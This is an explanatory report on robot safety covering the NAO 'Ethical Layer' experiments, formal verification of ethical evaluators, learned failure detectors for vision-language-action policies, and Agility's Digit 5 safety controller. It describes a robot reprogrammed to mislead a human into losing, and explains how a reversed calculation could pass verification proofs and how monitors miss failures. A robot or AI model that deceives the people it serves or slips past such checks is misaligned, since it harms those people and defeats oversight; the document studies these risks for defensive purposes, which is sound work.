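In the laboratory, a blue NAO was the assistant and a red NAO stood in for the human player. Two marked spots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The researchers told the blue robot which button was correct. The red robot did not have this information and walked towards a button the researchers had picked. It changed course only if the blue robot pointed to the other button, and stopped if the blue robot got in its way.

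About once a second, the Ethical Layer ran through three modules:

1. The generation module listed five actions for the blue robot: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. The prediction module worked out which button the human was approaching, by comparing the direction of its walk with the direction of each button. It then extended both robots' paths. If they would come within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both would stop there. If the action was pointing, it assumed that the human would go wherever the robot pointed.
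3. The evaluation module scored the predicted final positions and could impose the best action on the robot.

The score for either robot was

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25))),

where d is the predicted distance in metres from the wrong button. This gives an S-shaped curve. The score is about 0.08 on the wrong button, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres, and above 0.99 from 75 centimetres outwards. It therefore measures how well someone avoids losing. A player who stood still in the middle of the arena would score almost as well as one who won. The 2017 experiments used the same curve, and Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily, noting that other values led to similar behaviour.

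The module calculated one score for the human and one for the blue robot, and a single line of code determined which score was used. If the highest and lowest action values differed by more than 0.2, the layer imposed the action with the highest value. Otherwise, it did not intervene.

### One trial, three robots

Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart, the left one is correct, and the blue robot stands 1.5 metres from each. The red robot is walking towards the right button. If the blue robot does nothing, the red one ends up on the wrong button, so d, its distance from that button, is 0 and its score is 1 / (1 + exp(2.5)), or about 0.08. If the blue robot points left, the red one should turn round and end up 2 metres from the wrong button, with a score of almost 1.

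The table shows the calculation for all five actions with these invented distances. For the walk to the right button, the assumption is that the blue robot gets there first and the red one stops half a metre short.

| Blue robot's action | Human's distance from wrong button | Human's score | Robot's own score | Human's score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
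| Walk left (correct) | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Walk right (wrong) | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point left | 2 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point right | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |

If the line of code uses the human's score, pointing left scores highest and the robot is helpful. If it uses the robot's own score, the best action is to walk to the left button and take the prize while the human continues to the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield call this robot competitive. If the line puts a minus sign in front of the human's score, the three actions that leave the human at the wrong button tie for best, and in the experiment the robot did nothing.

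The minus sign had a more striking effect when the human was already walking to the correct button. The helpful robot left the human alone, and the competitive robot walked to the same button and blocked the human's way. The robot with the minus sign, which Vanderelst and Winfield call aggressive, pointed to the wrong button, and the human turned round and lost. The robot gained nothing by this, since its own score no longer counted.

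Nallur (2020) notes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that a small change in the code of the NAO that followed Asimov's laws, even a typo that the computer accepts, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

The changed line alone is not enough to predict what the robot will do. In the table, four of the competitive robot's five actions score 1.00, and walking left scores about four millionths higher than standing still. The robot moves only because the layer compares the best action with the worst. Under the 2017 rule, which compared the best action with the next best, all three robots would have stood still in this trial.

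### How much the experiment can show

Vanderelst and Winfield show three replications for each combination of robot type and starting choice, 18 trials in all. By the formula for clean runs, three successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. So few replications limit what the trials can show about how reliably the helpful robot would help, but they hardly affect the main point, because a minus sign reverses a ranking every time.

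The robots also relied on four overhead cameras, which tracked reflective beads on their helmets, and on a desktop computer, which controlled them over Wi-Fi. A humanoid in a kitchen would have to use its own cameras to work out where a person was heading, and a mistake could make even the helpful version stand by while the person went for the wrong cup.

The most important limitation is probably that the human was scripted. The red robot, which played the human, followed every suggestion, just as the prediction module assumed. A person who had lost money twice on the robot's advice would presumably stop taking it or do the opposite, and the aggressive robot could only do damage while its partner trusted it. But people follow advice from machines that have been right before, and a manufacturer or hacker could make the bad advice rare.

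### The case against ethical evaluators

Vanderelst and Winfield draw a broad conclusion from this small experiment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act ethically, a robot needs software that predicts what its actions will do to people and which outcomes those people want to avoid.
2. Someone can use the same predictions to exploit or hurt people.
3. In a robot with an explicit ethical evaluator, a few rules or numbers determine which of these happens.
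4. Other people can get at those rules, and engineers cannot guarantee to keep them out.
5. An ethical evaluator therefore adds a danger of its own, which may be too great in robots that can injure people.

The experiment supports the claim that helping and harming use the same predictions, a result Vanderelst and Winfield call hardly surprising. It also shows how little code can separate the two. The claim that ethical behaviour needs a model of people is true of Walter but not of every safeguard. A robot that stops when its arm touches something doesn't need to model what anybody wants, and reversing its rule would be much less useful to an attacker.

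The researchers edited their own program, so the experiment does not test whether outsiders can access the rules. On this point, the argument depends on three risks that Vanderelst and Winfield describe. First, an unscrupulous manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to make money from naive or vulnerable users. They compare this to Volkswagen, which was caught cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015. Second, if a robot has adjustable ethics settings, a user or support engineer might choose dangerous ones, by mistake or on purpose. Third, hackers might change the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this the most serious risk and imagine an attack on the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars.

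Winfield accepts that hackers can attack any robot, but argues in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that one without ethical rules is far harder to turn into a weapon. Explicit ethical rules concentrate control of the robot's behaviour in a few places, so an attacker has much less to change.

This reply works well for harm that requires some understanding of the victim. To cheat a player with an ordinary robot, a hacker would have to write software that infers where the player is heading and predicts how they will respond to advice. Walter already has that software. The reply is much weaker for crude violence. The robot in Urumqi kicked a child without anyone reversing its ethical rules, and a hacker with root access (full control over a humanoid's computer) could make the robot swing an arm at a bystander without any model of the bystander's wishes.

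The reply is also dated. In 2018 a robot that could predict people's behaviour was unusual, and it could do so because of its ethical evaluator. A humanoid that runs large vision and language models in 2026 may be able to recognise people and guess what they are doing even without ethical rules. If so, leaving out the evaluator would remove a protection but little of the robot's ability to do harm.

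Keeping the rules in one place also makes a reversal easier to find, because an engineer can spot a minus sign in a line of code but cannot check billions of weights the same way.

In August 2016, Winfield held in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (Winfield, 2016) that the benefits of such robots far outweighed the risks. By February 2018 Winfield was "not so sure" and had serious doubts about building ethical decisions into machines such as driverless cars. The experiment was the same, so Winfield seems to have reassessed how well anyone can protect the rules. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, also take the risks seriously but see good initial reasons for pursuing such machines. For humanoids, the risks are probably not worth taking if the evaluator replaces a simple force limit, but they are easier to justify if the robot's policy would otherwise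 go unchecked.

### Locking the rules, and what to do when the lock fails

Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for a dishonest manufacturer. They hope the fear of exposure and standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, will help. That hope would be more convincing if outsiders could inspect the evaluator, because customers are unlikely to notice subtly bad advice.

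They propose removing adjustable settings and having the manufacturer fix the rules in the software, where users and support engineers cannot change them. This would stop a careless user from altering the rules, but it would also stop a hospital from correcting a rule that turned out to be wrong for its patients. Every correction would require a software update, which attackers could also exploit.

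The paper suggests protecting the rules from hackers with strong encryption, or by making the robot authenticate them through a secure server, but says that neither is likely to stop a determined attacker willing to steal the keys. Encryption also hides the rules from accident investigators unless they have the key.

The two versions of the paper differ on how the robot should respond when authentication fails. In the earlier one, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a failure disables the whole robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps operating without them.

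A humanoid may be supporting an elderly person on the way to the bathroom when the internet connection drops. If disabling the robot cuts the power to its motors, it falls over, possibly onto the person. If losing the connection disables only the ethical rules, the robot keeps walking but may no longer react when the person heads for the stairs, and others in the house might not notice the difference. An attacker who could not forge a new set of rules could then disable the existing ones by blocking the connection.

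Carrying on without the rules is still better than carrying on with reversed ones, but it is reckless unless the robot has other protections that do not depend on the Ethical Layer. A third response, probably better for a humanoid, is to switch to a few simple actions that its designers have prepared, such as steadying the person, putting down what it is carrying and calling for help. Pagliarani and colleagues call for such a predefined fallback when no action has a positive safety margin. A failed authentication seems an equally good reason to use it.

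### What mathematicians proved about the evaluator

Testing can show that an evaluator chose well in certain trials, while formal verification aims to prove that a program meets a stated requirement in every case. The Bristol researchers and computer scientists at the University of Liverpool used model checking, in which a tool checks every state that a model of the program can reach for violations of the requirement.

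Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, began by rewriting the e-puck evaluator for the tool and replacing the laboratory floor with a 5-by-5 grid. They could not prove that no human would ever fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. But they proved that a human did not fall in if the robot's software registered both the danger and a safe path to that person. In the grid, one human never fell in and the other fell in about 72 per cent of the time. These figures are very different from the physical results, mainly because the simulated robot could cross the whole grid in one move.

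They also tested the evaluator on its own. The tool gave it four possible actions and tried every combination of four bad outcomes for each, which makes 65,536 cases. The evaluator never selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every other action.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, then verified an evaluator that ran on a real NAO. They first had to replace the scoring formula with a ranked series of comparisons. A formula can produce any number, which gives the verification tool far too many states to search, and people find it hard to follow. The new evaluator ranked actions first by how far they kept the human from danger, then by how well they carried out an order, then by how safe they were for the robot. If two actions were still tied and the human was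 close to danger, it ranked the one with the shorter walk higher, because a NAO may fall over on the way.

The tool proved that the evaluator's choices followed Bremner and colleagues' version of Asimov's three laws. With two actions to choose from, it covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute per law. With three actions, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding some assumptions, chiefly that if action A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. The tool then took about three days per law and covered 1.7 million states. The researchers consider three actions enough to verify the layer, although the robot compared five in their rescue experiments.

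The proofs take the robot's predictions as given. In one experiment, the simulation got the travel times wrong and the NAO approached the other robot from the side instead of head-on. The rescue still worked because the layer replanned about once a second. If the rescue had failed, the proof would still have been valid, because the evaluator would have chosen correctly based on the predictions it received. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) suggests that engineers verify the ethical rules separately from the accuracy of the parts that supply the evidence.

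Because of this division, the tool could miss the reversed line. It would detect a minus sign in the ranked series of comparisons, because the proof would fail. But it treats the answer to each comparison, such as which of two actions leaves the human closer to danger, as an outside input and tries every possible answer. If somebody reversed the calculation that produces the answer, all three proofs would still succeed while the robot led people into danger. The tool would also not detect a wrong value for the distance that counts as dangerous, which Bremner and colleagues set at 1.5 metres for most experiments and 1 metre for another.

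The researchers' NAO logged positions, scores, comparisons and the rule behind each choice. After such a change, the log would list human safety as the reason for a harmful action, but an investigator could expose the error by recalculating the distances from the stored positions. The proof applies only to the version of the evaluator that the researchers checked, so anyone who relies on it also needs evidence that the robot has loaded that version, such as an attestation signed by protected hardware.

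## Failure detectors: can a robot tell that it is going wrong?

The NAO's evaluator compared five actions using rules its programmers had written for one game. Nobody can write such rules for everything a VLA might be asked to do, so researchers train failure detectors on examples. They let a robot attempt tasks hundreds of times, note which attempts failed, and train a small program to raise an alarm when a later attempt looks likely to fail.

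*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for recent VLAs of 80 to 90 per cent on tasks from their training, but only 30 to 60 per cent on new ones, so there are many failures to learn from. An early alarm could let the robot stop, back up or ask for help.

### Reading the policy's activations

When a VLA processes a camera image, each layer of its network turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and the last layer's activations become the movement. The detector in *SAFE*, which has the same name, reads them just before that happens. It works as follows:

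1. The researchers run the VLA on many tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They do not record when a failed run went wrong.
2. At every step of a run, they copy the last layer's activations and combine them into a single list, e.
3. A small network, g, turns this list into one number, and a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. In one version of SAFE, these numbers add up over the run, so the failure score after t steps is σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)). A brief oddity hardly matters, but a lasting one drives the score up.
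5. Training adjusts g so that scores rise in failed runs and stay low in successful ones. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.
6. In use, the robot raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The scoring adds less than a millisecond to each of the VLA's decisions.

Failures on different tasks seem to produce similar activations, so the detector may work even on a task it was not trained on. When Gu and colleagues plotted the activations of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, those from failing runs of quite different tasks moved into the same region. In one run, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

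The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. On new tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78 per cent and the best alternative 74. The researchers also tested the detectors on a real Franka arm, using 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. SAFE again did best, but no detector got above 64 per cent on new tasks, so even the best ranked the pair wrongly more than one time in three. Successes and failures were also mixed together in the plot for the real arm. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

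Simulated tests can also make a detector look better than it is. In LIBERO's tasks, a successful run stops when the job is done, while a failed run continues until time is up, so a detector can tell them apart by length alone. Gu and colleagues therefore compared runs at equal lengths. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that a detector that only counted steps got a perfect score. The score of a simple detector that checks how long the arm has been stuck dropped from 98 to 64 when they gave it only the early part of each run.

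### The moment a run goes wrong

SAFE's training counts every step of a failed run as failing. If a robot picks up a carrot perfectly but drops it at the last second, even the grasp counts as failing. Several later detectors try to correct this.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a detector called VLA-TuG and discarded everything after the mistake from its training data. They reasoned that a detector needs to learn what comes before a failure, while footage of a cup on the floor teaches it what failure looks like. Google's Gemini model marked when each failure began in the videos, at a cost of about one cent per failed run. VLA-TuG also reads a different part of the VLA, the one that processes images and words, and predicts what kind of failure is coming. On new simulated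 tasks it predicted the right kind about a quarter of the time, compared with one in seven for guessing.

Each detector's score reflects how many failures it caught before the mistake, at false alarm rates of up to 40 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the detector raises an alarm. Random alarms would score 20 at best. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39 and SAFE 30. On a real Kinova arm they scored 26 and 25, effectively a tie and not far above chance.

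The detector in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first learned from rough signs of trouble in the robot's movements, such as freezing, flailing or abrupt changes of plan. People then marked the moment of failure in only about 15 per cent of the runs, the ones the detector was least certain about. With π0 on new simulated tasks, the detector scored 90.5 at telling failing moments from normal ones, against 76.6 for SAFE. It did slightly worse than SAFE with OpenVLA, which plans only one movement at a time and so offers fewer of these signs.

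Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a detector without marking the moment when a run went wrong, so the detector has to find that moment itself. Training requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one, and scores within a failed run to be higher after their sharpest jump than before it. In simulation and on a real xArm 6, the detector was up to 11.7 per cent more accurate than the best comparable one.

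The new detector mostly wins in each of these papers, so tests by other groups are a useful check. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt FailureSpot from its description and tested it on new tasks in their own simulation, where it scored 20 and SAFE scored 40. SAFE also scored lower in another group's tests. For OpenVLA on new tasks, it scored about 73 in its own paper and at most 57 in Ma and colleagues' tests, where it had three tasks to learn from instead of seven. The ranking probably depends as much on the test as on the detectors.

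### Changed plans, predicted futures and a second model

Collecting failures can be expensive, and with a heavy robot it is dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no failed runs and raises an alarm if either of two signals gets too high.

One signal measures how far the activations f have strayed from their average μ in the policy's training data:

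(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ describes how much the activations normally vary, and in which directions. A deviation counts heavily if the training data hardly ever vary that way.

The other signal compares successive plans, which overlap because many VLAs plan further ahead than they act. Suppose a VLA plans ten steps, carries out five and then plans again. The last five steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first five of the new one, and the two should roughly agree if nothing is wrong. VLA-FAIL calculates a score by dividing the disagreement by how far the hand is moving. A 2-centimetre difference scores 0.5 if the hand moves 4 centimetres, but only 0.05 if it moves 40. The detector smooths this score over time because a single change of plan is often harmless.

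In tests with two VLAs on six real tasks and in LIBERO-Plus, disagreement between plans exposed jerky, erratic movement, while the distance signal was better at detecting when a robot kept repeating the same failing attempt. Combining the two signals added only about a millisecond to π0.5's 77, but accuracy varied a lot between tasks. With π0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.96 on one stacking task and 0.63 on a task with cups.

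*ReAP*, by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), moves the detector outside the policy. A separate vision network estimates from the camera images how much the scene resembles a failure. Before the arm moves, another network uses the policy's proposed movement to predict what the vision network's output would be afterwards. The NAO's Ethical Layer also predicted outcomes, but with hand-written geometry. ReAP's predictor got worse when the researchers swapped in movements from a different run of the same task, so it seems to use the proposed movement.

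The most general approach is to use a second vision-language model to assess from camera images whether the task is going well. Such a model might recognise that the robot has picked up a plate instead of a cup, even if the movement was flawless. But it is slow and tends to detect failures only once they are obvious. Park and colleagues report that their small detector beat a monitor of this kind by 13.1 per cent in accuracy and ran more than 2,000 times faster.

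| Detector | What it reads | What it learns from | Tests on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Last-layer activations | Whole runs, successful and failed | Franka arm, 13 tasks |
| VLA-TuG | Activations for images and words | Failed runs up to the mistake, and successful runs | Kinova arm, 8 tasks |
| Hide-and-Seek | Activations behind the movements | Whole runs, successful and failed | xArm 6 |
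| FailureSpot | Activations | Signs of trouble in movements, some marked failures | None |
| VLA-FAIL | Activations, overlap between plans | The policy's training data | Six tasks |
| ReAP | Camera images, proposed movements | Whole runs, successful and failed | Three tasks |

### Setting the alarm

A failure score is no use until somebody decides how high is too high. Most of these detectors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that takes the threshold from successful runs. In its simplest form, an engineer collects n successful runs that played no part in the training and notes the highest score in each. The engineer then chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, a, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score with rank

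k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up.

For 99 runs and a rate of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If another successful run is of the same kind as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off the alarm only if its score is in the top ten, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening.

The argument holds however good or bad the detector is, but the method limits only false alarms, not missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would also keep false alarms to 10 per cent, and would miss nine failures out of ten.

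The method also needs enough successful runs to set the threshold. With n runs, the guaranteed false alarm rate cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), because the formula would otherwise give a rank greater than n. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 such runs on their real arm, and the lowest rate that 12 runs can guarantee is about 8 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 per cent takes at least 99 runs.

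The threshold, like a streak of clean test runs, is valid only for one version of the policy. After a software update, the engineer should set it again with new runs and probably retrain the detector. If nobody does this, the old detector will still produce scores that look normal.

### When the tasks are new

The calculation depends on the new run being of the same kind as the old ones, which is not the case after a distribution shift. On new tasks, SAFE's false alarm rate exceeded its target in three of five test settings. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned a SAFE-style detector for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 26.5 per cent.

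Podolinsky and colleagues measured most thoroughly how false alarms increase on new tasks. They repeated their simulated experiment 14 times with different splits of the data, including splits that held back an entire skill. With the simple conformal threshold and a target false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the actual rate averaged 19 per cent on familiar tasks and 37 per cent on new ones. On new tasks, the rate stayed within the target in only three of the 14 repeats.

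VLA-TuG instead chooses its threshold from 181 candidates. Each candidate must pass a strict statistical test on two requirements, a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught before the mistake. If none passes, the method supplies no threshold. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in up to 86 per cent of repeats, compared with at most 21 per cent for the simple conformal method at the same targets.

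That comparison slightly favours VLA-TuG. The method refused in seven of the repeats, and the 86 per cent means that the limit held in six of the other seven. At the loosest target, the figure was 40 per cent. A conformal threshold that varies during the run, as SAFE's does, managed 29 per cent at one of these targets. At a target of 10 per cent false alarms, VLA-TuG refused every time. Its caution also makes it miss failures or catch them too late. At the 15 per cent target, one of the two with the 86 per cent figure, the detector caught only about 27 per cent of failures on new tasks in time.

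Even so, refusing to give a threshold seems right, because the manufacturer then learns before delivery that the detector is not good enough. The conformal formula returns a threshold whenever there are enough runs to rank, even if the detector is poor.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches 90 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of successful tasks would be excellent by the standards of the tests above. If the robot fails at 5 per cent of its tasks, about one in three of the detector's alarms would be real. In 1,000 tasks, the robot would fail 50 times, and the detector would catch 45 of those failures. It would also raise false alarms in 95 of the 950 successful tasks, so 45 of its 140 alarms would be real.

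In general, if p is the share of tasks that fail, D the share of failures detected and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F).

This problem gets worse as the policy improves. If the robot fails at only 1 per cent of its tasks, about one in twelve of the same detector's alarms will be correct. Someone who has responded to eleven false alarms may well ignore the next one.

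Alarms tend to be more reliable in published tests than they would be on a robot that rarely fails, because so many of the test runs fail. In the simulation that Podolinsky and colleagues used to check their thresholds, about 58 per cent of runs failed. With false alarms in at most 20 per cent of successful runs and early detection of at least 35 per cent of failures, they could guarantee that at least 71 per cent of alarms would be real. For a robot that fails 5 per cent of the time, the same limits guarantee only 8 per cent.

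### Is the alarm worth acting on?

An alarm can be correct but come too late, for example after the robot has spilled the milk. *RESCUE* tests whether acting on alarms improves the outcome. The experiments ran in simulation, where researchers can save the state of the robot and its surroundings, return to it and try something else. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this about 128,000 times with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

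The researchers resumed each failed run from its saved moments, either letting the VLA continue or running a short recovery routine first. The arm froze, put down whatever it was holding and backed away, and then the VLA took over again. They called a moment recoverable if the robot would then succeed at least half the time. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Plus, 14 contained a recoverable moment if the VLA continued, and 34 if the recovery routine was also available. In the other 32, neither response would have worked at least half the time, no matter when the alarm came. Recovery could also do harm. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, it lowered the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43.

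The robot can also give up and start again after somebody resets the scene. The researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run continues until time is up and costs about 0.23. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7 per cent of its runs, so over 100 runs a perfect detector that stopped every failure at the first step would save 13.7 × 0.23, or about 3.1. But each false alarm wastes about 1.24, because somebody must reset the scene and the robot must repeat a job it was about to finish. Two and a half false alarms would cancel the saving, which is a false alarm rate of 2.9 per cent over the 86.3 successful runs. Across the two VLAs and different assumptions about timing, the break-even rate for a perfect detector was between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent.

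Real detectors fell far short of this. They passed on ordinary measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms did not clearly cost less than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons. Results were better for the weakened policies, which fail often, and a SAFE-style detector saved money in three of six tests on them.

This result seriously challenges the usual way of grading detectors, but it depends on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in *RESCUE* was a robot running out of time, and nothing broke. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to ten resets. By the same formula, a perfect detector that stopped every failure before the damage could raise false alarms in up to about 57 per cent of successful runs and still be worth using. A warehouse might do better to let its robots keep trying, while a robot that carries hot coffee past a child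 should stop even for a doubtful alarm.

### Does the detector share the policy's blind spots?

SAFE, VLA-TuG, Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot all use a policy's own activations to judge whether it is failing. Such a detector can tell two situations apart only if they produce different activations. If a VLA processes a glass vase just as it would a plastic cup, the activations for the two will be nearly identical. The robot will then grip the vase too hard, and the detector will miss the error because it cannot distinguish the vase from the cup.

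Seligmann and colleagues concede part of this. They acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both the activations and the movements look normal, for example when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Such failures are not rare. When Podolinsky and colleagues sorted the failures in their largest simulation, they found that robots acting on the wrong object made up the biggest group, at 37 per cent. This fits the LIBERO-Plus finding that VLAs tend to ignore their instructions.

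*ReAP* offers more direct evidence. Its vision network never uses the policy's activations, and without the predictor it beat SAFE in three of four simulated settings. With OpenVLA, beating SAFE did not even require training the whole vision network on failures. Averaged features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, scored 0.635 against SAFE's 0.622 on a measure that rewards early and accurate alarms.

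However, SAFE does better than chance on new tasks, so the activations must contain signs of failure that the policy does not use. Training taught the policy to imitate movements but did not reward it for stopping when things went badly. Detectors outside the policy are not always better. With π0, ReAP's vision network alone did slightly worse than SAFE, and on a real robot folding cloth, SAFE beat the complete ReAP system. An outside detector that uses the robot's own cameras is also affected by glare on them.

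Average scores are not enough to judge this objection, because two detectors with the same score may miss the same failures or different ones. Suppose each detector misses 20 per cent of failures. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of failures will get past both, and a robot that runs both is much safer. If they miss the same failures, 20 per cent will still get past and the second detector adds nothing. A good test would sort failures by kind and count how many of each kind both detectors miss. The objection is probably right about wrong objects and ignored instructions, but overstated for dropped cups and stuck arms, which tend to disturb the robot's movements as well.

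### From arms to humanoids

Very little of this evidence comes from humanoids. The Franka, the Kinova and the xArm are all single arms, and the simulated tests also involve handling objects. VLA-TuG comes closest because one of the models it reads, GR00T N1.7, belongs to a family that NVIDIA developed for humanoids. But the researchers ran that model on simulated arms and the Kinova. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well detectors like theirs transfer from one robot body to another.

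Detectors that read a VLA's activations will probably work less well on humanoids. A humanoid's viewpoint keeps changing, so the activations will vary more than they do with an arm at a fixed table, even when nothing is wrong. The detectors may also miss failures that begin outside the VLA. If a foot slips, the first signs appear in the joint sensors and the whole-body controller, and may reach the VLA only through a tilting camera image. In simulation with GR00T, VLA-TuG produced a new score every 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough to catch a bad grasp but slow for a fall, since a one-centimetre lean can nearly triple in half a second.

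An arm at a table can also pause while someone checks the alarm, but a humanoid may be in mid-stride with a full cup when the score crosses the threshold. At 1,000 tasks a day, the detector in the base-rate example would stop the humanoid 95 times a day when nothing was wrong, and each of those stops would have to be safe.

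## Agility's humanoid and the case for a separate safety system

On 15 September 2026 the American company Agility, known until March as Agility Robotics, unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid it designed to work near people without a fence. The robot is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Earlier models worked behind barriers. To keep people safe without them, Digit 5 has a separate safety controller that can override the software that carries out the robot's tasks.

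### What Digit 5 does when someone comes near

Digit 5 detects people using AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor, and can then move out of the way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which a person turns a corner and the robot drops to its knees. The robot also signals with light and sound when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

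Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's own account of the design, defines cooperative safety as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. This is narrower than the term may suggest, because it excludes tasks that bring the robot close to a person, such as handing someone a cup.

### Overriding a policy without understanding it

Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at MIT, asks what a robot will do when the AI that controls it gives a wrong command, according to Technology Magazine's *New NVIDIA Halos Tech Secures Agility Humanoid Robots*. The computer scientist Lui Sha gave a general answer in 2001, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Let the complex software run, but have a simple, well-tested system take over before it does damage. Applied to a humanoid, the argument goes roughly like this:

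1. Nobody can check in advance everything a learned policy might do.
2. Whether the robot's body can injure someone depends mostly on a few physical quantities, such as its distance from the person, its speed and its force.
3. A small program can compare these quantities with fixed limits, and engineers can check that program thoroughly.
4. If the program can always bring the robot into a safe state in time, the robot will not hit anyone, however badly the policy behaves.

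The small program is attractive because it does not have to be updated each time the policy changes. It needs no examples of failed tasks, unlike a learned failure detector, and no theory of what people want, unlike the NAO's Ethical Layer. But it needs correct measurements and a safe state for the robot to go to, and both are difficult to provide on a humanoid.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

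In machine safety, a category 0 stop cuts power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control and then lose power. In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to rest and the power stays on. Category 0 is the easiest to trust on a robot arm, because brakes clamp the joints when the power goes and hardly anything else has to work.

A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall. If Digit 5 toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor about 1.8 metres away at roughly 7 metres per second. Its joints would probably fold and shorten the fall, but the 129-kilogram robot would still land on whatever was underneath.

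Agility's third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. The next version had a safety PLC, a small industrial computer dedicated to safety, which could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also had a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

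Even a category 1 stop ends with the power off, so the robot must first get into a posture it can hold without its motors. This is probably why Digit 5 kneels. If it stayed standing, it would have to keep balancing, and people's safety would depend partly on its balance software.

Kneeling also takes balance. A program that only compares distances with limits cannot lower a 129-kilogram body to the floor, so a more complicated controller has to do it. A crash could disable the safe stop when people need it if that controller runs on the main computer, but running it separately makes the safety system less simple. *Built for the Real World* does not explain which computer balances the robot on the way down, so an assessor should ask. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, called the result a "complex safe motion system" in a remark to Ars Technica that Tangermann quotes.

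### How reliable the chain must be

A protective stop is a safety function, meaning that its failure would directly raise the risk of injury. On Digit 5, sensors and software detect a person, a safety controller decides on a response, and the motors carry it out. The stop depends on each of these steps and on the messages between the parts. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the earlier Digit sent these messages by FailSafe over EtherCAT. This protocol adds checks to every message, and a device goes into its safe state if a valid message does not arrive in time.

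The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions into performance levels by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that the stop would not work if someone needed it. A related scale uses safety integrity levels, or SILs. The last column applies the failure rates to 500 robots that each run 20 hours a day for a year, a total of 3.65 million hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL | Failures a year among 500 robots |
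|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | none | 37 to 365 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 330,000 | 1 | 11 to 37 |
| c | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 | 4 to 11 |
| d | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

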